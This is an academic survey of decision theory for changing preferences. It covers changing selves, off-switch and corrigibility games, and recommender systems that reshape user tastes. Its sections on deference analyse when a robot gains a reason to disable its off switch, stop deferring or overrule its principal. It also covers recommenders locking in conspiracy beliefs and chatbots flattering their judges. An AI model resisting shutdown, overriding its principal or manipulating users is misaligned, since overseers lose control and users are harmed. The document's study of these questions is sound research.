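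Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical help because it leaves the weights on different selves so open. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign up now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to the self closer to his present one, he should sign. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew could allow a self to get more weight because its values are morally better. But Fernanda would then have to judge which values are better by other means, and the averaging would mainly check that her reasons fitted together.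 Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, raise a similar question about economic models that divide a person into several selves, asking which self has the authority to say what is good for her.

Weights that depend on closeness can also change over time. Suppose the woman has a place on an adoption list. Today her present self has a weight of 0.7, so she prefers childlessness by 6 to 5.5 and pays 0.2 to give up the place. A year later, the parent she might become seems closer. The weight of her present self falls to 0.5, so she prefers parenthood by 6.5 to 6 and pays another 0.2 to get the place back. She again has a place on the list, but she has lost 0.4.

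The philosopher Arif Ahmed used this kind of exploitation to argue against Parfit's view that people may care less about selves to whom they are less connected. Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation does not make a person irrational. Anyone whose tastes change may sell a guitar and later buy it back for more. But the woman could foresee her change of mind, and if she expects to want the place back, she has a practical reason to keep it for the year.

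### Selves who will never exist

In Pettigrew's formula, an outcome's score depends only on the values of selves who exist in that outcome. The values a woman would have as a parent therefore count when scoring parenthood but not childlessness, and vice versa for the values she would have if she stayed childless. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) defends a similar restriction, using the example of someone considering marriage who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single.

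| | Score for marriage | Score for single life |
|---|---|---|
| Later self, if she marries | 4 | 7 |
| Later self, if she stays single | 9 | 5 |

If we add the scores that both later selves would give each life, marriage gets 13 and single life gets 12. But 9 of marriage's 13 points come from the longing for marriage she would feel if she stayed single, and if she marries, she will never feel it. Bykvist argues that what is prudent for someone doesn't depend on how she would have felt about a life if she had not led it. That leaves the 4 she would give marriage if she married and the 5 she would give single life if she stayed single, so she should stay single, even though she will then wish she had married.

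Counting every possible self would also change the advice about parenthood. Suppose the two later selves share the weight 1 − w equally, and the later childless self would score parenthood 4. If the later parent would score childlessness 3, parenthood scores higher overall only when w is below 0.5. If she would score childlessness 7, parenthood never scores higher overall, even though she would be just as happy as a parent in both cases.

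Counting every self makes measurement easier. Each self would score both options, so the scores need a common unit but not the common zero that Aneri needed when she chose between two careers. But easier measurement doesn't give a self a stake in a life that she will never compare with her own, so Bykvist's restriction seems the better choice.

The restriction also shows what is wrong with choosing something just because one will be glad of it. Pettigrew's Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceived now, she would love that particular child and would not exchange it for another, but if she waited, she would love the later child as much. Suppose both later selves score their own outcome 9, while Deborah's present self scores conceiving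 now 2 and waiting 8. Waiting then scores higher overall whenever her present self has any weight.

### A group whose tastes respond to its choices

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, study the same problem for a group. They use a Markov decision process in which the state is a *profile*, a list of every member's current utility function. In each period, a planner chooses one alternative for the whole group, and this choice affects the probability of each profile in the next period. A reward R(U, x) scores choosing alternative x when the profile is U.

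They impose four axioms on the reward:

- If every member prefers one alternative to another, the reward must be higher for the first.
- How the reward ranks two alternatives may depend only on the members' utilities for those two.
- Exchanging utility functions among the members must not change the ranking.
- Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a different constant to each member's, must not change the ranking either.

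Adapting a theorem from the study of fixed preferences, Kulkarni and Neth conclude that the reward must be *quasi-utilitarian*, meaning that it is some increasing function f of the members' total utility:

$$R(U,x)=f\Big(\sum_i U_i(x)\Big)$$

They then assume that the planner should maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Imagine a town council that decides each year whether to allow cars in the centre. Every resident now scores a year with cars 6 and a year without them 4. After one year without cars, everybody would come to score such a year 9. Let f be the total itself. Banning cars for good is then better than allowing them for good if

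$$4(1-\gamma)+9\gamma>6$$

This holds when γ is above 0.4. The calculation is the same as for the prospective parent, with 1 − γ replacing the weight on her present self. A discount factor of γ = 0.9, which sounds like modest impatience, gives the residents' present taste a weight of only 0.1.

The council would therefore ban cars although every resident wants to keep them. David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, who had earlier studied groups with changing preferences, held that an organisation should never choose something when all its members prefer an alternative. Kulkarni and Neth think this requirement is no longer compelling once present choices affect later tastes. Their first axiom applies only to a single year's reward, and banning cars does earn a lower reward in the first year. But their planner scores each year by that year's taste alone, so Pettigrew's objection to the permanent utility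 function applies here too. The planner will change people's values whenever the new values are sufficiently easier to satisfy.

The model also assumes that the planner knows every member's utilities and the probability of each change, and that the membership stays the same. It does not specify the function f, and the choice of f affects the policy. Without discounting, totals of 9 and then 1 are better than totals of 5 and then 4 if f leaves the totals unchanged, but worse if f takes their square roots.

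A more serious gap is that all four axioms are about how to rank alternatives for a given profile, so they do not determine how to compare different tastes or which tastes the council should give its residents. Suppose the council's reward included a bonus of 4 per resident for every year the residents had their present taste. The bonus would be the same with or without cars that year, so it would not change the ranking for any profile, and the reward would still satisfy every axiom. But allowing cars would now yield 10 per resident each year, while banning them would yield 8 in the first year and 9 after that, so the council would keep the cars whatever the value of γ. Kulkarni and Neth rule out such bonuses by using the same f for every profile, a further assumption that their axioms do not imply.

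## An assistant that does not know what its principal wants

An assistant often has to act for a *principal*, the person whose utility it should serve, without knowing her utility function. The town council's planner knew every resident's utility function, but the adviser who booked dinner for a client didn't know the client's and couldn't reach him to ask. Most assistants can ask, so they also have to decide when asking is better than acting.

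Computer scientists study this choice because it bears on whether people can stop a machine. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a robot would lose this reason if it were trying to serve a human and were unsure what she wanted.

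### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, which has utility U for the human. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields the larger of U and 0, whatever U is. This is never less than the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off, so the same is true on average:

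$$E[\max(U,0)]\;\geq\;\max(E[U],\,0)$$

If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. When it would otherwise have acted, its gain from deferring is the average loss the human prevents, E[max(−U, 0)]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

Neth takes a numerical example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that her utility for the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, and not booking has utility 0. Booking at once therefore has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and her average utility when she approves is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth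 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant should still ask, but asking now gains only 0.5.

The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about U from her choice, and it would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. A robot that already knows U gains nothing by deferring, even to a rational human, and it loses if she might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, it would be irresponsible to give the toddler access to an off switch.

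The game also takes for granted that the robot wants to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is itself a difficult open problem. (A *corrigible* machine is one that lets people correct it or turn it off.)

### Answers that may be wrong

Alice may lie or deceive herself, or the assistant may mishear her. Neth supposes that, whichever way she really feels, there is a probability ε that the assistant gets the wrong answer. In the second hotel example, asking and then doing as she says is worth

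$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)\times45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times5=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

If ε is above about 1.2%, this is less than 40, so the assistant should book without asking. The same calculation for the first example gives 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10 until ε reaches 31%.

| Range of Alice's utility | Book at once | Ask, answers always right | Ask, 2% of answers wrong | Error rate above which booking at once is better |
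|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 17.5 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.7 | 1.2% |

The limit of 1.2% is so low partly because Neth's Alice is as likely to refuse a hotel she would love as one she would barely like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider a human who seldom makes a mistake when much is at stake. She allows the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

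where a larger β means more mistakes. If Alice answers in this way in the second example, asking remains better until β is about 6.7. At that point she answers wrongly about 8% of the time, but most of her mistakes concern hotels that she would only slightly like or dislike. An assistant therefore needs to know how much its principal's errors cost as well as how often she makes them.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. When 2% of answers are wrong, an assistant that could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself would expect 40, because it would book regardless of her answer. Even after a refusal, it would think it likely enough that she had answered wrongly to make booking worthwhile. Hearing her answer therefore doesn't change the expected value. Deferring is worth less than 40 because it commits the assistant to following her answer, so it can't book after a refusal.

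One could argue that an assistant should overrule an answer that is probably wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. It also studies robots that have the wrong model of what she cares about or how rational she is, and suggests that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

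Neth accepts that overruling Alice looks reasonable if the assistant started with reasonable probabilities. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers who couldn't write down the right utility function could rely on the human to correct the robot. If the human's answers may be wrong, the designers have to get the robot's initial probabilities right, which may be just as hard. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, similarly demands that a system have an incentive to accept human direction even if its code contains some errors.

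Neth also objects that a machine might not value learning at all. The theorem about free information doesn't cover agents that might revise their probabilities wrongly or that give extra weight to the worst case, and a real machine could be either kind. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would at best approximate it. Designers might also want a machine to give extra weight to the worst case, as many people do.

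These objections show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often an assistant would fail to defer. Neth allows that it might still defer most of the time, but argues that a single failure could be catastrophic if the act were irreversible. Russell's example of such an act is a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange.

### When each side knows something the other does not

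The human in the off-switch game is assumed to know everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is either an old version or a new one, and the assistant has code that works on only one of the two. She can see only the version, and the assistant can see only the code. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

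| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old version expects −1 from running the code and refuses, while a user with the new version expects 2 and approves, so the average payoff is 1. The best policy is to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code. Old code then yields 1 on average. New code yields 5 on the new version and nothing on the old one, where the user refuses it, so it averages 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. The assistant sometimes runs code without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational, because a user with the old version would refuse harmless code that she can't tell from dangerous code.

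The two players agree on the value of every outcome, so the obstacle to deference here is ordinary uncertainty about the world. Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, or if the other can tell it everything, that player can decide alone without loss. In the original game, the human is the better-informed player.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask her less. In a variant with three operating systems, if the user sees only whether her version begins with 1 or 2, the best policy is for the assistant always to ask. If she sees the full version number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Better information never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally, but it can change which questions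 are worth asking. Letting the assistant send one more message can also make it defer less, and in some games an assistant that would always ask then hardly ever does.

People may not play optimally. If the user ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to ask, giving her more information can lower the payoff. An assistant trying to help her could then have a reason to keep her less informed.

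### Learning what the principal wants from her choices

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot an initial belief about U without specifying where it comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has the robot form its belief from the human's past choices. She might compare pairs of risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility for every amount, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep to the usual one or let her choose.

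If the human is rational and the robot is unsure of her utilities, deferring to her is always optimal. If she makes random errors and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is never optimal. If she makes errors and the robot is unsure, whether it should defer depends on how large her errors and its uncertainty are. In 1,000 simulations, the robot saw 30 noisy comparisons and estimated the utilities in one of four ways. It never deferred when it used only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does. With the other three methods, which tracked uncertainty, it sometimes deferred, and the results differed little among them.

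The robot with the single estimate could be badly wrong about her taste, but it decided as if it knew that taste exactly, so by its calculation asking her could only introduce error. The simulations confirm a theorem and don't involve real people, but they show that a robot needs to represent its ignorance to act on it. Benavoli and colleagues also find that the human has no reason to misreport her choices, at least when her errors are not random, because the robot tries to maximise her payoff.

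Adding a penalty for each message weakens deference further. A robot without uncertainty then never defers, even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues had to express this penalty as a fraction of the human's utility for the usual dish, because comparisons between dishes don't determine the unit of her utility function.

### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

A robot that defers because it is unsure what a human wants has less reason to defer as it learns her preferences. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* attributes this problem, called *fully updated deference*, to Yudkowsky and others. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider class of games in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows.) Once the robot knows her utilities, it gains nothing by asking her before it acts, and it does better not to ask if asking has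 any drawback or she might wrongly refuse.

This may do little harm if the robot has learned its owner's utilities correctly. But if its model of her is wrong, it can become certain of something false. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a robot convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the robot may conclude that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes, in which case her protest can't correct it.

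The prospect of learning can also make a robot resist being switched off, even before it has learned anything. Switching off is irreversible, like damming the valley, while a robot that stays on can use what it learns later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide whether to act.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows this in a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first, which is worth −1 a round, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot learns that the first action is bad but learns nothing about the second. If it thinks the second is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 a round, staying on to propose it is worth ½ × 99 = 49.5, and switching off is worth 0. This reason to disobey disappears if the human can also answer "wait". The human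 can then reject the first action without ending the game, so the robot can infer from an order to switch off that the second action isn't worth trying either.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure. If nothing it observes could reduce its uncertainty, it can average the possible utility functions into one and act on the average as if it were certain. If the human's behaviour reduces its uncertainty, the robot has a reason to defer, but it may eventually learn enough to stop deferring. Exaggerated doubt also makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that its average payoff is highest when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty lowers the payoff more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

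Other proposals make obedience independent of what the robot knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives absolute priority to an instruction to shut down, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. Such a priority wouldn't weaken as the robot learned, but the robot would also have to obey a mistaken order, including one from the toddler in the car.

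### What drift changes

If the principal's taste keeps changing, the assistant can never finish learning it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the value of deferring for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal bell curve. Suppose the curve has a positive mean m and a standard deviation s. If the human is rational, their result simplifies to

$$s\,\varphi(m/s)-m\,\Phi(-m/s)$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. If her taste is fixed, s shrinks towards zero as the robot learns, and so does the value of asking.

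Suppose U drifts as the shopper's liking for bananas does, and the assistant gets one equally noisy observation of U each day. The variance of its belief then never falls below about 0.105, so s stays at about 0.32. The table compares this with a fixed taste after 100 observations, when the variance is 0.01 and still falling. The last column applies Neth's kind of error to the drifting taste.

| Mean, m | Chance that she would refuse, drifting taste | Value of asking, drifting taste | Value of asking, fixed taste | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
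|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 0.085 | 0.008 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.009 | practically 0 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001 | practically 0 | 0.01% |

Drift therefore gives the assistant a lasting reason to ask, but a substantial one only when the decision is close. If m is 1, even a tiny inconvenience from asking outweighs the benefit. Some inconvenience is hard to avoid, since nobody wants a household robot that asks permission before rinsing each plate. Waiting for an answer may also let somebody else act first. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether machines that would each defer on their own still defer when there are several of them.

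A confident assistant should still ask occasionally if it has no other evidence. Suppose m is 1, asking costs 0.01, and the daily observations stop. The variance then grows by 0.01 a day, and asking becomes worthwhile after about 23 days. If the assistant wrongly assumed that her taste was fixed, it would never ask again in this case, and it would undervalue asking when a decision was close. If it had given 100 observations equal weight, it would be as overconfident as the shopper who did the same with her bananas. At m = 0.1, it would then value asking at 0.008 instead of about 0.19, so it would wrongly decline to ask at a cost of 0.05.

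These calculations assume that the action takes effect as soon as the principal approves it. If it takes effect later, her taste may change in between. Suppose Alice won't stay at the second hotel until next year, and the assistant should satisfy the taste she has then. Suppose also that, whichever way she will feel next year, there is a 2% chance that she feels the opposite way today. Then her answer today is wrong as often as in Neth's example, and the assistant does better to book without asking. It would do even better to ask just before the trip, if the hotel still has a room and asking doesn't change what she wants. But if the assistant should satisfy the taste she has today, her answer today is right, and it should ask now.

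## A recommender system that can change what its users want

The assistant booking Alice's hotel had to guess what she would want next year, but nothing it did would change what she wanted. A *recommender system*, the software that chooses which videos, posts or articles to show a user, learns his tastes from what he views, which also shapes those tastes.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that online platforms affect people in this way. In one experiment on 689,003 people, changes to Facebook feeds altered the emotions users expressed. In another, researchers cut off randomly chosen people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. These people followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment shows that a system learned to change tastes because doing so raised its score. Carroll and colleagues leave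 open whether current recommenders have learned to do this, and ask what we should want a recommender to do if it could change its users' tastes.

### One reward function for each taste state

Their model is a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, in which the taste state can change along with the state of the world. Each taste state θ has its own *reward function* R_θ, a utility function that scores a single step. It can score any step, including one that the person goes through in a different taste state. For example, a sober man can have views about how a bartender should treat him once he is drunk.

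The score of a policy π under one taste state is the expected sum of that state's rewards over H steps:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)=E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy has the highest score under every taste state that the person could reach.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then leaves him alone for a step, he goes back to his natural taste.

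| Bob's taste state | Score for being left alone | Score for being shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The system should never show the user conspiracy theories if it is judged by his natural taste, even if he has come to want them. If it is judged by his influenced taste instead, it should always show them, even if he has stopped wanting them. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous, even though the system knows every score and every effect of its actions.

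The next table compares two ways of adding up Bob's scores when he starts with his natural taste. *Real-time scoring* uses his taste at the beginning of each step, while *initial scoring* uses his starting taste for every step.

| Steps | Real-time scoring: leave him alone | Real-time scoring: show conspiracy theories | Initial scoring: leave him alone | Initial scoring: show conspiracy theories |
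|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | 50 | −500 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

Under real-time scoring, Bob dislikes the first step but likes all the later ones, so influencing him is the better policy once there are at least three steps. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time uses something close to real-time scoring, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

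Initial scoring protects Bob only because he started with his natural taste. If the system first learns his scores after he has become a conspiracy theorist, showing him more conspiracy theories earns 100 a step and leaving him alone earns −100. If he then lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, since a conspiracy theorist would again say he wants conspiracy theories.

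### Why the taste state cannot choose its own judge

Making Bob's taste part of the state of the world, and giving the system one reward function that depends on it, doesn't determine how to score the step that converts him. Bob starts that step with one taste and ends it with another. The step scores −100 by the first taste and 100 by the second. The usual practice is to use the taste at the start of each step, but that is real-time scoring, chosen without an argument for it.

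Carroll and colleagues show that real-time scoring can favour influencing a person even if she would rather be left alone, both before and after the influence. Suppose she scores being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once the system has influenced her, she scores being left alone 25 and being influenced 20. Over five steps, leaving her alone yields a total of 25, while influencing her on every step but the last yields 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85.

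This result depends on the zero point, as did Aneri's comparison of two careers. If we subtract 20 from every score in the second taste state, her preferences in that state stay the same, but the total from influencing her falls to 5. Someone who believes the original numbers measure her happiness may still think she should be influenced. Carroll and colleagues would respect her autonomy, since all her reward functions agree.

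One could also defend real-time scoring in Bob's case. If his scores are accurate, lasting satisfaction is perhaps worth a single bad step. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes that a period's value is the sum of its moments' values, and that Bob's scores before and after the change are on the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

A defender might add that if Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored the first step much lower. Any score below −800 would have protected him over ten steps. But then the influenced Bob could raise his scores to cancel the change, the natural Bob could lower his again, and so on indefinitely.

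### Long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time scoring creates a reason to influence people in a class of problems. In these problems, the person has two possible tastes, every action has a deterministic effect, and one action permanently changes the person's taste. Let r₀ be the highest long-run average reward per step that the system can earn without ever changing the taste. If the system can earn a higher average, r₁, after the change, then every optimal policy changes the taste when the horizon is long enough.

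The reason is that the cost of changing the taste is paid once, but the gain recurs at every step. If the total cost is C, influence becomes worthwhile roughly when

$$H>\frac{C}{r_1-r_0}$$

For Bob, C is 200, because the first step scores −100 instead of the 100 that each later step scores. The limit is 200/(100 − 10), or about 2.2, so influencing him gives a higher total score if there are three or more steps. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because Bob's taste can change back, but the arithmetic is the same. One taste only has to be a little easier to satisfy than the other for influence to score higher eventually, so the influence doesn't have to be harmful or dramatic.

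A short horizon can create other reasons to influence people, even though it seems the natural remedy. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site scores clickbait 8 and ordinary news 6. After one dose of clickbait she permanently loses her trust, and then scores news 2 and clickbait 0. (The example is from Carroll and colleagues, with invented numbers.) A system that maximizes only the next visit's score will show her clickbait, because 8 is more than 6. Its total over ten visits will be 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, compared with 60 if it had shown her news throughout. A system that maximizes the total over all ten visits will show her news for the first nine and clickbait on the last.

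Planning only one step ahead therefore protects Bob but misleads the reader, while planning ten steps ahead protects the reader but not Bob. With these numbers, a system that always looked two steps ahead would treat both well. But if the reader's trust took three visits to fall, no horizon would protect them both. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influencing the user is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and warn that a longer horizon could also let a system discover how to make people addicted.

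It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans, because one that chooses a single item at a time can still act as if it planned further ahead. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, each by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session, which depends partly on what the system will show next. If engineers keep retraining such a system on data from its latest version, each round can improve its policy a little. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session. This result may not hold exactly for real recommenders, because their predictions contain errors and engineers filter the results.

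### Eight ways to score a history

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues turn to the choice of evaluator. They compare eight objectives, including initial scoring, which evaluates outcomes by the user's initial preferences. Their example of Derek, adapted from Parfit, shows why a system with this objective can still change a user, even though doing so doesn't alter the preferences used for scoring.

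Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he was a poet, he would hate the life and score every step of it −10, so his real-time score after twenty steps would be −200. Under initial scoring, the assistant would still make him a poet and keep him one, because that is what he wanted most at the start. Changing his taste isn't the assistant's goal, but it can't give him the life he wanted without doing so.

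| Objective | Which reward function scores each step | What it gets right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one for the taste at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | It favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The one for the taste at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | It favours any influence that people end up approving of |
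| Initial | The one for the taste at the start | Changing the later taste doesn't change the judge | It locks in early tastes and can lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts | An average over the tastes the person might have had by then without the system | It allows for ordinary growth | It can't favour a better taste than the person would have reached alone, and can still favour influence |
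| Constrained real-time | The one for the taste at that step, using only policies that leave the course of tastes unchanged | It prevents influence | It rules out welcome influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic | The one for the taste at that step, looking one step ahead | The system can't plan to profit from later tastes | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | The one for a single chosen taste | It works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still move the person away from that taste |
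| ParetoUD | All of them, each comparing the policy with inaction | The system makes things worse by no taste | It often permits only inaction |

Constrained real-time scoring requires a definition of influence. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a policy influences a person if it makes any history of taste states more or less likely than it would have been if the system had taken no action.

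The next table shows what seven of the objectives recommend. Bob starts with his natural taste, Derek with his ambition and the reader with her trust in the site. Privileged scoring is left out because its recommendation depends on which taste someone chooses to privilege.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories, if there are at least three steps | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait on the last visit |
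| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Only the two most cautious objectives avoid all three kinds of bad influence. Final scoring is the most permissive about converting Bob. It favours doing so even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob scores that step 100, while an unconverted Bob would score being left alone 10. Pettigrew's weighted average of selves would be a ninth objective, and choosing the weights would raise the same question of whose judgement should count.

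Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Developers often train chatbots on the judgements of people who compare finished answers, which is close to final scoring. A chatbot trained this way can score well by flattering the people who judge it, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If developers instead learn a user's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them over a long series of conversations, the objective is closer to initial scoring. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them when it first learned his preferences.

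These matches depend on strong simplifying assumptions, including that the system can tell what taste state a person is in and that people's tastes all change in the same way. If these assumptions don't hold, the system learns a mixture of many people's tastes at different times, and it is hard to say whose preferences it serves.

### Influence that every taste accepts

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable taste state scores it at least as high as inaction:

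$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

ParetoUD picks a policy that meets this condition and is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other policy that meets the condition is at least as good under every taste state and better under at least one. It compares policies using each taste state's scores separately, so the scores don't need a common scale.

The rule can permit an assistant to influence what its user wants. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade them to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but in every taste state they rank staying stuck last. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

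Bob's tastes don't agree in this way. By his natural taste, his total falls by 110 each time the system shows him conspiracy theories instead of leaving him alone, so only inaction is permitted. By his influenced taste, leaving him alone is worse by 200 a step, but this doesn't change the result. The system can depart from inaction only if the departure is no worse by any taste state, whereas inaction is always permitted.

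The more tastes a system could produce, the more grounds there are for vetoing a recommendation. Suppose a fitness app could make its user hate exercise. That possible taste could be grounds for vetoing any advice to exercise, even if the app would never produce it. Bykvist would ignore the judgements of selves who never exist, so he would not count this taste.

It is also unclear what inaction means for a recommender, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in the clickbait example and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If news is the default, the rule rejects clickbait, because under the disillusioned taste clickbait scores 0 and news scores 2. If clickbait is the default, the rule rejects news, because under the trusting taste news scores 6 and clickbait scores 8. In both cases, the site keeps showing what it showed by default.

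### Which influence is legitimate

Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples suggests that no rule based on the scores alone will work. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then scores nudges 100 and being left alone −100.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two acts have the same effects. But many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Real-time scoring favors influencing both, while ParetoUD leaves both alone. No rule that uses only the scores and the law of change can treat the two cases differently. Some people would say that nudging Diana is paternalistic, but anyone who wants to treat her differently from Bob needs to know more about how their tastes change.

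Kanwal and Tran try to supply this. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, and they regard some influence on tastes as natural and unavoidable. Their model separates a person's beliefs from his tastes, and the system's own acts from the design of the interface around them. The system should try to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within five limits:

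- *Inner coherence*: it must not cause too much conflict among the person's momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: by the taste he has at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: his tastes must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system must not worsen the factual errors that affect his preferences.
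- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what he wants, the more it should keep his future options open.

Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he is glad to be one. Final scoring has the same weakness. Bounded influence could protect him, but if his tastes change as much as Diana's, a limit strict enough to protect Bob would also stop her trainer. Epistemic integrity separates the two cases, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while the trainer can nudge Diana without misleading her.

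But a recommender can also change tastes without spreading any falsehood, for instance by showing so many short clips that a user loses patience with long films. Kanwal and Tran would use bounded influence in such cases. If π is the system's policy and π₀ the baseline, they require

$$\sum_{t}d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\leq B$$

where d measures the distance between two expected taste states and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to each step. The baseline might be minimal intervention, or for a teaching program, what a human tutor would do.

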